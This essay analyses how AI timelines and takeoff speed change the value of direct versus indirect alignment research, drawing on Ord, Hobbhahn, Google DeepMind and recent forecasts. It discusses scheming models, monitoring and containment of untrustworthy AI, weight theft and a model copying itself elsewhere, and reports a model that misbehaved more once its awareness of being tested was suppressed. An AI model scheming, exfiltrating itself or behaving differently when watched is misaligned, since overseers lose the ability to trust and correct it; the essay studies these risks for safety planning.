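# How AI timelines and takeoff speed change the value of direct and indirect alignment research

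## Direct and indirect research, timelines and takeoff speed

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many researchers expect AI systems to become more capable than the people who supervise them, and a very capable system with the wrong goals could do enormous damage and resist correction. Alignment researchers in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes cannot pursue every promising project, so they argue about priorities. Much of the argument depends on how soon AI will transform the world and how fast it will improve once it can do research as well as people can.

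Direct alignment work produces something that goes into AI systems, or into the way companies train and run them, to make those systems safer. One example is a program that monitors an AI agent's actions and flags the suspicious ones. Indirect work reduces risk by changing what other people do. Examples include a fellowship that trains physics graduates to become alignment researchers and an experiment whose main audience is a legislature.

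Direct and indirect research sometimes overlap. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that direct work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. It makes sense to label a project by the main way its researchers expect it to lower the risk.

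### Timelines, takeoff and the critical period

"Timelines" are forecasts of when transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, will arrive. A useful forecast is a probability distribution over years, because a single date hides the forecaster's uncertainty. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, had a median at that time of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. That range is much wider than most people would picture if they heard that the median was four years away.

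Forecasters also mean different things by arrival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events people have in mind: an AI system with some particular capability, a visible effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research with humans functionally out of the loop, an open takeover, and human extinction. He adds a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. Years could separate these events, so a forecast date is of little use to a planner unless the forecaster specifies which event it refers to.

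Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. It is separate from the arrival date. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence three months later, or human-level AI in 2027 and a slow climb through the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates something close to takeoff speed alone, the time between AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that plainly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine out of ten fields. It gives a 25% chance that this gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four years and 75% that it is under ten. Given those estimates, a planner who knew the arrival date exactly would still not know whether the gap would last a few months or more than a decade.

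Timelines and takeoff speed are separate but related. Forethought's note gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if human-level AI arrives later. First, if each improvement in AI is hard, expensive or time-consuming to find, AI will both reach human level late and move past it slowly. Second, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Developers will probably automate the faster of these feedback loops earlier, so an early takeoff would probably be driven by software and happen quickly.

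The deadline for alignment work depends on both timelines and takeoff speed. The critical period is when people make the decisive choices about powerful AI, after which new work helps little. Mowshowitz's Point of No Return would mark its end. Its start is vaguer, but a reasonable marker is Ord's threshold, the point at which AI could take over the world if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord picks that point because plans that come to fruition later "are likely to be significantly disrupted". A cautious planner therefore aims to finish before the critical period starts. If takeoff is slow, the period might last years, and work that arrived partway through could still do some good.

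The last term is payoff lag, the time between starting a piece of work and its first effect on the risk. Work is usually published before it has this effect. If a team writes a monitoring tool in four months and a company takes another eight to install it, the lag is a year. Ord estimates that the lag for a book is about five years, including planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for it to come out, and then another year or more for readers to act on it.

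### Route and speed

Both direct and indirect research can reduce risk quickly or slowly. People in the field often say that short timelines favour direct work, but in doing so they confuse how a project reduces risk with how quickly it does.

| | Fast (months to about two years) | Slow (five years or more) |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | A monitoring tool that flags dangerous actions by AI agents | Conceptual work on the basic theory of agents, goals and alignment |
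| **Indirect** | A demonstration: an experiment that shows policymakers a dangerous AI behaviour is real | A training programme that brings students into alignment research |

The confusion is understandable because the most familiar indirect work, field-building, tends to be slow, while the most familiar direct work, engineering on current models, tends to be quick. Field-building means recruiting, training and organising people so that more alignment work happens later. Someone who thinks only of the monitoring tool and the training programme will see route and speed as the same thing.

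The other two cells do not fit the pattern. Conceptual work is direct because it aims at a theory that developers can eventually build on, but a researcher who starts from the foundations may need many years to produce anything a developer can use. A demonstration is indirect because it makes no system safer by itself, but a small team can run one in months and brief officials the week after. Its lag also includes the time an official or a company takes to react, which the team does not control. A monitoring tool has a similar dependence, since it protects nobody until a company installs it.

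Ord's list of projects that pay off only after a number of years includes both direct and indirect work, such as foundational research, founding a field, completing a PhD and training promising students. Forethought's note also sorts strategies by how long they take. Forethought considers outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do so in 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now look most valuable if the early date is right.

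So short timelines favour fast work, whether direct or indirect. A researcher who takes this to mean direct work could drop an indirect project, such as a demonstration, that would have been ready in time, and keep a direct one, such as a theoretical programme, that will not be.

### The lag rule

The basic calculation is short. Call the payoff of a project *V*, its lag *L*, and the time until the critical period *T*. Then

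expected value = *V* × P(*T* > *L*),

that is, the payoff times the probability that the critical period comes after the lag.

In an invented example, a two-year project is worth 1 if it finishes in time, and a six-year project is worth 4. If there is a 50% chance of having two years and a 10% chance of having six, the shorter project has the higher expected value, at 0.5 against 0.4. If those chances are 90% and 70%, the longer project does, at 2.8 against 0.9. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the research is direct or indirect, so the six-year project could be a theory of agency or a doctoral programme.

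In this example, the choice between projects depends on how likely four more years are, given that the next two pass without the critical period arriving. Because the slow project is four times as valuable, it wins whenever this conditional chance is above 25%. The chance is 20% under the pessimistic odds and 78% under the generous odds. Becoming more pessimistic about the next two years is a reason to switch to the quick project only if it also lowers this conditional chance. Otherwise, both projects' scores shrink in proportion.

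Ord applies the same arithmetic to a real decision, whether to write another book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book with a five-year lag keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. This discount is mild enough that an option otherwise twice as good as its rival would still be clearly better.

The rule is crude, and some of what it omits can change the answer. It assigns no value to a project finished a month after the critical period starts, but projects are often partly useful before they are finished. Two years into a six-year programme, some students have already learned enough to help and some theorems may already be of use. The rule therefore undervalues slow work that produces useful results along the way, though not projects that are useless until the last step.

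It also assumes that a project is equally valuable whenever AI arrives, which is doubtful. Forethought's note uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a given effort if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and treats the probability of that timeline separately. One source of leverage is neglectedness. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each of them will have counted for more. Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later. He thinks this gives direct work done now an extra multiplier, in some cases larger than the discount for work that may arrive too late. Timing therefore gives some support to direct work, but because of neglectedness rather than lag.

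A monitoring tool built for this year's models may be obsolete in 2032, or a later team may build on it, and the people who wrote it will have learned from the work. A single payoff at a single date does not capture any of this. The rule also does not settle whether slow work can wait. Forethought warns that some work for long timelines takes more resources or becomes less useful if nobody starts it early, which is a reason not to leave all the slow projects until there is clearly time for them.

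### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The rule requires a probability distribution for *T*, and forecasters differ widely over it. The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) uses two thresholds. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think it will likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

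A report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then projected forward in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker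 evidence than it looks.

The same group had already changed its views twice within the year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had moved back toward shorter timelines, with Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028. That threshold is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Anyone who began a six-year project in December 2025 because of the new model would have seen its forecasters change their minds twice within the project's first year.

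Other forecasters moved in the same direction in November, but not as far. The forecasting group Sentinel estimates when there will be an AI system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Its forecasters' aggregate estimate had ranged from 2028 to 2050, and the median of their individual medians was 2031. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the group had since moved its date to about 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

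Ord's forecast is much later and wider, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He published it eight months before the AI Futures Project's update, so it doesn't account for the METR report. Recent experience gives some reason to discount the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and AI experts had mostly expected too little, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. However, these predictions were about near-term capabilities, so their accuracy is weaker evidence about whether the last steps to transformative AI will be quick.

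The 2027 and 2038 forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. Lifland and colleagues' nearest date is for AI that can replace researchers inside a company, while Ord's is for AI that is already doubling the pace of science and technology worldwide. If takeoff is fast, those events fall close together, and nearly all of the gap reflects real disagreement. If takeoff is slow, the events could be several years apart, and both forecasts could be roughly right.

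In the invented example, the better choice depends on the forecast. Counting from March 2026, Ord's distribution gives a better than 90% chance of having two years and a somewhat under 80% chance of having six, so the quick project scores a little over 0.9 and the slow one around 3. If the deadline is instead Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Lifland and colleagues' figures, counted from November, give the quick project at most a 35–65% chance of finishing in time, and the slow one less. The slow project would still score higher if, once the world had reached late 2028 without such AI, the chance of another four years were better than one in four. Few people who expect AI to be automating its own research by then would put the chance that high. Two researchers can therefore agree on how much a training programme would achieve and how long it would take, yet disagree about whether to fund it. Differences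 in timelines account for much of the dispute over direct and indirect work.

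## The case for building capacity first

If the critical period is decades away, the training programme looks like a very good investment. Ord (2014) made this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, relying on a survey of experts who expected it to be decades away. He asked when an hour of work does most to reduce existential risk in general, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and used AI as his main example. He concluded that people should put more of the next decade's effort into building capacity, and leave more of the research on particular risks to the decades after that.

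Ord uses "capacity" to mean people, money, skills, influence and a good sense of direction. He calls building it "meta-level" work, which covers most indirect work, such as recruitment, but also a researcher's own education. He describes five effects that determine when work is most valuable. Nearsightedness favours waiting, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early.

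### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines a woman who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, or that regulation was a better approach than technical work. Mainstream AI researchers might also have done the same work anyway. In each case she would have wasted part of the decade, and she could have wasted less by waiting until she knew more. Ord doesn't blame her for not foreseeing the future, but he thinks she put herself needlessly "at the mercy of bad luck".

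The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. Later researchers may also have better tools. AI's history since 2014 gives this some support. As Ord noted in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, large language models and the transformer design behind them did not exist nine years earlier. A researcher in 2014 could not have tested a monitoring tool on the kind of system that companies now need to monitor.

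Some resources keep their value whatever the main threat turns out to be. Ord lists political influence, advocates, money and earning potential. If a donor saves for AI safety and engineered pandemics prove to be the main danger, the donor can spend the money on those instead, but a researcher can't redirect ten years of theorems about self-improving programs in the same way.

### Reasons to start early

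Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading the wrong way and, if so, redirecting it. Ord gives the example of effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can) who are training specialists to fight one particular risk when they should be building up more general-purpose labour. An earlier correction is worth more because less effort is misdirected. Ord counts his own essay as course setting.

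Self-improvement is worth more early because there is more time left to use it. Someone who plans to get a university degree should do so at the start of their career. The same goes for improving time management, gaining political influence and making an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse. Ord includes only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. The simplest way is to invest the money from an hour's work, which at a few per cent a year above inflation would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do much better, because some recruits go on to recruit others. Ord thinks a movement could grow by double-digit percentages each year, and that an extra hour of movement building early on "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later work. Growth levels off once the movement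 has reached the people who are easiest to interest. If the plateau lasts a long time, Ord suggests treating the early push as self-improvement, like an organisation increasing the amount it can raise from $10,000 a year to $1,000,000 a year and staying at that level.

Serial depth is the number of steps in a project that people must finish one after another. The builders of a skyscraper, for example, must put up the structure of one storey before starting the next. Deep research may work the same way, and if so, many researchers arriving late will get in each other's way. This is a reason to begin some direct research early, but Ord is less certain of it than of the other effects. The business examples he knows involve a couple of years at most, and he can't say how the benefit of a longer head start compares with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

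### Ord's numbers and his exceptions

Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He finds it equally plausible that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value. Measured against the same baseline, growth or direction work would then be more than a hundred times as valuable as early research. These figures are guesses, and Ord asks for quantitative models to improve on them, but his conclusion could hold even if they are far off. If early research had half the value of later research, and growth work had twice the value, growth work would still be four times as valuable as early research.

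Ord allows for some early research on specific risks. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible, or which part of it to work on. It may also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who would do far more work than the pioneers could. Ord thinks it helps with fundraising and recruitment too, because a movement would struggle to survive if its ideas stayed abstract for long. In each case he values the research for its effect on later effort, so he sees no conflict with his main argument.

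These exceptions may cover more than he suggests. An early commenter on Ord's essay argued in July 2014 that a movement needs something to form around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research rather than just talk about it. The commenter added that concrete work teaches lessons that planning can't, and that a movement that postpones its research might disband before doing any. If good research is one of the best recruiting tools, moving effort from research to recruitment could slow recruitment down. A funder would also find it hard to say whether an early experiment belongs in the research budget or the recruitment budget, because it could both solve a problem and attract people.

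### What 25 to 35 years does for the argument

Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay something like 25 to 35 years off, based on a survey that *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes in full. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machine intelligence would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, the median was 2050.

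That horizon matters a lot because growth compounds. If effort grows at a rate *g* each year, one unit of it becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* units after *t* years. Ord doesn't commit to a rate, so the rates here are illustrative.

| Growth per year | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 25% | 1.6 times | 9.3 times | 265 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 58 times | about 25,000 times |

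The last figure is a warning, since a field of 100 people that grew 50% a year for 25 years would reach 2.5 million, and growth would level off long before that. Ord's return of a hundred hours for one requires much slower growth, either 20% a year for 25 years or 14% a year for 35. To get the same return in two years, a movement would have to grow tenfold each year.

At 25% a year, effort multiplies tenfold in a little over ten years but only about 1.6 times in two. Growth could still be worthwhile over two years, but it would leave little margin for error. Over 25 years, recruiters could be a fifth as effective as they hoped and still multiply their effort more than fiftyfold. Over two years, a recruit who needs twelve months of training uses up half the time, and research hours gained in the last few weeks are nearly worthless.

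Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when timelines are short. A researcher who expects the critical period in two years can run experiments on systems fairly similar to the dangerous ones, and has a much better idea of which problems need solving. Short timelines therefore reduce both the disadvantage of doing direct research early and the benefit of growing the field. Serial depth matters more, because a project with two years of steps that must be done in sequence has to start immediately to finish in time. All these changes favour starting direct work now.

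Recruitment can also be worthwhile without compounding. Suppose a recruiter spends 200 hours finding an experienced engineer and placing them in a safety team, where the engineer works 2,000 hours in the first year. This indirect work quickly yields ten hours of safety work for each hour of recruiting, even if the engineer recruits no one else. But a full-time recruiter who could repeat this would bring in about ten people a year, so if the field grows by only 25% a year, either very few people are recruiting or such opportunities are scarce. Over a short horizon, a funder should therefore give more weight to how soon each recruit becomes useful and how many suitable people remain to be found than to the field's growth rate.

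Ord also left out the survey's early tail. The median respondent gave a one-in-ten chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, only eight years after he wrote. He later added a paragraph to his essay accepting Cotton-Barratt's reply, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), that some early direct work is a sensible hedge against AI arriving early. But the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, so anyone who dated the critical period from superintelligence instead of human-level AI would have allowed more time for growth.

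Forecasts in late 2026 leave far less time for capacity to grow. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, a recruitment drive that starts now has about a year to compound. At 25% annual growth, that turns four researchers into five. Ord's current median of 2038 leaves twelve years, enough for nearly fifteenfold growth at the same rate. People who accept all five of Ord's effects can therefore still give a funder opposite advice if their forecasts differ.

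### The costs of growing quickly

Ord warns that a movement can have strong reasons not to grow as fast as it can. Rapid growth might dilute the quality of its work, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. It may be tempting to recruit harder anyway when time is short, because that is when faster growth helps most.

Newcomers could have so much influence because they make up a large share of a fast-growing field. If nobody leaves, a field that grows 25% in a year ends it with a fifth of its members having joined that year, and a field that doubles ends it with half. When a field doubles, the older members have to train an average of one newcomer each, and if they are also the best researchers, the field loses research they would otherwise have done. The newcomers might still improve the field, for example if its priorities are mistaken and they don't share them.

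Collapse would do more damage than dilution, because it would end the compounding that justified the early investment. A movement that doubles every year for three years and then falls apart has done less about a risk in the 2040s than one that grows at 10% a year and survives. This is why it makes sense that Ord counts organisational stability as a form of self-improvement. If the deadline is only two years away, a movement that will collapse in its fifth year could still do useful work in time. A planner with short timelines can therefore tolerate more fragility, but will regret it if AI arrives late.

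### A second look in 2026

On 16 January 2026, Toby Tremlett reopened discussion of Ord's essay, then more than eleven years old, on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. He asked whether the community had allocated its resources correctly in the decade since, or should have concentrated more on funding, power, general expertise, and its own size and cohesion. He also polled readers on whether it should have "invested more in community growth at the expense of research".

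The few people who explained their answers leaned towards growth, with reservations. Mjreard thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that it had several times taken people and money away from projects that were good at producing growth. He didn't want to be very confident, because that would mean questioning what had been "a pretty marked success". Ulf Graf thought it might have been worth investing in the kind of growth the School for Moral Ambition pursues, and credited the school with getting Harvard students to consider a meaningful career over a highly paid one. Clara Torres Latorre said she answered as she did largely because she thinks people with short AI timelines dominate the discussion more than their case deserves.

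Three comments from people who chose to reply can't settle the matter, and the commenters were judging effective altruism as a whole, not just alignment research. To settle it, we would need to estimate how many of today's researchers would have entered the field without organised recruitment, and what the recruiters would otherwise have discovered. Torres Latorre's comment does show that timelines influence how people judge the past as well as how they plan.

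In 2014, Ord proposed an emphasis on building capacity for "the next decade", with more specific research to follow. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, that would not by itself show that his advice was bad when he gave it. The benefits of an hour of movement building in 2014 would have had thirteen years to grow, long enough to multiply about eighteenfold at 25% a year. Using the same advice for the next decade is harder to defend. Ord still recommends some slow projects, and he argues in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) that a five-year project with a large enough benefit can be worth the risk of finishing too late. But the decade for which he proposed an emphasis on capacity ended in 2024.

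## The case for techniques that can be used within a few years

Ord's advice assumed that people had decades to act, whereas Marius Hobbhahn planned for two or three years. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, January 2025), he asked how to prepare for an AI system that could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but the essay gives his personal opinion. The 2027 date was his median forecast, but he thinks anyone who gives such a scenario more than about a 10% chance should want a plan for it.

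Hobbhahn sets up the problem with a thought experiment in which a company tells him it fully believes it will build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. The company will carry out whatever plan he gives it, which is a big advantage that real researchers lack. But it won't accept a delay of more than three months, so he can't ask for a long pause or propose research that would pay off in 2032.

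### The plan

Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals. The first is to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, he wants companies to have reached at least the fourth of five security levels in a report by RAND, an American research institute. If someone steals the weights and runs a copy, or the model copies itself to another computer, nobody can be sure that the company's safety measures still apply.

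The second goal is that the first AI system to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming. Scheming means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A company would still meet the goal if the model schemed but staff caught or stopped it. Hobbhahn hopes the company would then use this system for safety research, including work on how to align its successors.

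He makes deliberately conservative assumptions because he wants a plan that would work without good luck. He assumes no major breakthroughs in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) or in methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, so researchers have only improved versions of the tools they had in 2025. He also assumes that governments sign no major treaties, developers keep training models in much the same way, and nobody stops racing. Some of these assumptions could easily prove too pessimistic.

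Hobbhahn then sorts the work into two layers. In the first, which he considers essential, companies keep their models' written reasoning readable, watch what the models do, limit the damage an untrustworthy model could cause, and test whether these safeguards work. This layer also includes computer security and research into how scheming develops. The second layer contains improvements to current training methods, more fundamental research, greater openness about companies' safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. He compares this approach to fitting a car with brakes before considering airbags or seatbelts.

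### Choosing work by when it will be ready

Hobbhahn's priorities imply that researchers should prefer work that fits current models, needs no new paradigm, and could be adopted by a developer within months, though he doesn't state this as a general rule. In terms of the lag rule, research and adoption together must fit within two or three years.

Fundamental research most clearly loses value when timelines are short. Hobbhahn likes work on interpretability and supervision and wants it to continue, but he considers "figuring out the fundamentals first" too risky a bet with so little time. He would like some of these researchers to apply their best existing methods to situations that resemble automated AI research, for example by using an interpretability technique to build the best detector of bad behaviour they can for a company's most advanced model. He also tentatively suggests that they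 could write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later.

A safety-first culture is less promising for the same reason. The kind he has in mind probably exists only in militaries today, and he doubts that AI companies could build it in time. He would settle for leaders who agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause, and who actively look for that evidence.

Indirect work can still rank highly if it is quick. For example, Hobbhahn's first layer includes demonstrations that help company leaders and policymakers see a danger as real and urgent.

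Hobbhahn suspects that some of the security measures a company will need when it automates its research take a few years to develop and don't feel urgent beforehand. A manager who always picked the quickest project would never start them. Preferring quicker projects makes sense when they could do the same job as slower ones.

### Objections to the plan

One commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time, and so had left out work that might make them react. A plan built around governments would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, emergency preparations, and proposals ready for when politicians become much more worried. The commenter thought it too confident to say that the US government is unlikely to act within two years, because incidents or persuasive demonstrations could change the politics quickly, and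 ChatGPT had already led the government to get more involved than many people expected. Hobbhahn answered that he would love to see such a plan written out.

Another reader asked how a well-aligned system at one company would stop someone else from building a dangerous one, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 only nine weeks after o1. This is a serious gap in the argument, and more technical work inside the leading company would not obviously fill it. But the objection affects which fast projects to include, not whether to prefer fast work, since briefing officials can be as quick as building a monitoring tool.

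Another objection was that the plan provides a backup for alignment but not alignment itself. The commenter argued that containment works until it fails, and that tests help only if companies stop using models that the tests show to be scheming. A company in a race might keep using them. Hobbhahn's essay partly answers this by arguing that the safeguards only have to hold until AI systems are capable and trustworthy enough to make much faster progress on alignment. The commenter's own view was fairly close to this. He thought current training methods, if aimed at making models follow instructions, might get developers safely to AI that can improve on those methods.

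The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the next researcher should work on. Hobbhahn places better alignment training in his second layer, and the commenter would give it more attention now. If companies are likely to ignore warnings from detectors, the commenter has the better case, because the detectors would do little good.

Hobbhahn conceded a third point. He had written that any plan without the whole first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. A commenter who broadly liked the plan replied that keeping a model's reasoning readable and monitoring it would probably be enough, even without the other safeguards, to stop the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully. Hobbhahn agreed that his wording was too strong and revised his claim to say that leaving these measures out would create more risk than he thinks humanity should accept. This matters when choosing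 a project because, if several safeguards overlap, adding another reduces the risk by less than it would alone.

Another commenter objected to his security goal, arguing that even the fourth security level would not stop the most capable states if they made stealing the weights a top priority. Hobbhahn thought companies probably could not implement everything the fifth level requires in two or three years. If both are right, his first minimum goal is too low to protect against those states, and companies can't reach the higher one in time without outside help. The commenter suggested government assistance as one remedy, which raises the first objection again.

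### The forecast and what happened

Hobbhahn gave an unusually specific forecast, so it is possible to check the early part of it.

| Year | What Hobbhahn expected in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI reliably does machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours, and sometimes does research fit for a conference workshop |
| 2026 | AI reliably does eight-hour tasks, and sometimes does novel research fit for a top conference |
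| 2027 | AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company |
| 2028 | Companies have 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers, and AI can do nearly every knowledge-based job |
| 2029 | AI can do more than 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 |
| 2030 | Billions of superhuman AI systems operate throughout society |

The best measure for the first two rows is a model's "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

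Hobbhahn's forecast for 2025 therefore came true if a 50% success rate is enough, but he wrote "reliably". METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Better models followed before the end of the year, but if the 80% horizon doubled every four months from August, it would have reached about an hour by December and two hours around May 2026, so by that standard his forecast was some months too early.

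The 2026 row looks better. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that used much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is still about five and a half times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be around seven hours, close to Hobbhahn's eight.

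However, an eight-hour task in these tests is easier than a day of a researcher's job. METR's older tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose completion times were used as the human baseline were new to each project. An experienced employee could do many of these tasks faster, and also does work that no program can score.

This matters most for the forecast about research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but training a model to choose a good research direction is harder. These tests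 suggest that the hardest part of replacing a top researcher may be deciding which papers are worth writing, though they don't show that AI can't produce a conference-quality paper.

It is still unclear whether 2027 is right, though Hobbhahn's date agrees with Lifland and colleagues' forecast of November 2026. Hobbhahn had also thought such a system might exist by the end of 2025 or in 2026, but this had not happened when Lifland and colleagues wrote. Opinion moved a lot between the two forecasts. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes a fashion for short timelines in early 2025, scepticism later that year, and a sudden return to short timelines in early 2026.

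If the 2027 date holds, the time available has shrunk from two or three years to about one. Some projects that passed Hobbhahn's test in January 2025 would fail it if they started now.

### Research teams that made the move

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar argument in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). They are very uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that a developer could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. They put most of their effort into measures that fit easily into the way companies train models today. They acknowledge that more theoretical approaches could give stronger guarantees, but it is unclear whether those would be ready in time. The measures they favour are ready sooner "but with rough edges".

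Shah and colleagues also consider what happens if they are wrong to expect the current way of building AI to continue. If progress stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it was meant to address. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, the danger remains and many of their plans no longer apply. A paradigm change is therefore a greater threat to the value of near-term work than a slowdown. They think such a change is unlikely soon, because the current approach has most of the money and expertise and no rival shows comparable promise.

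Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, in the hope that a full understanding would make many safety problems easier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains the team's move to narrower problems on which it can measure progress with today's models. The team gives substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years, and it particularly values work that would be useful in that window because it considers those scenarios the most important to influence. It also considers early scenarios easier to study, since current models will resemble the dangerous ones more closely.

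But short timelines were only one of the team's reasons, and perhaps not the main one. The team was also disappointed by its earlier progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and judged the results by a technical measure of accuracy. Six months after the paper that inspired much of this work, the team felt it had learned little about whether the technique could do what it wanted. It learned more by trying the technique on practical tasks, where it often did no better than simpler methods.

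For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the best adjustment from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. Google DeepMind's team concluded that a partial understanding of a model can be enough to fix a practical problem just before release.

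The team says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because researchers tend to make more progress when they can test it. The timing of the change fits this account. According to *Neel Nanda*, a profile from MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, the team's leader had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. Short timelines seem to have strengthened a case that disappointing results had already made. Someone with much longer timelines could therefore accept most of the team's reasoning, so the team's decision is only weak evidence that short timelines alone require such a change.

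One commenter criticised the decision, arguing that asking how each project will pay off within ten years steers researchers away from important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. The team grants that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and thinks part of the field should pursue it. But it argues that the next interpretability researcher should probably be more practical, because researchers already favour the work they find most interesting. This advice depends partly on whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which the team finds hard to judge.

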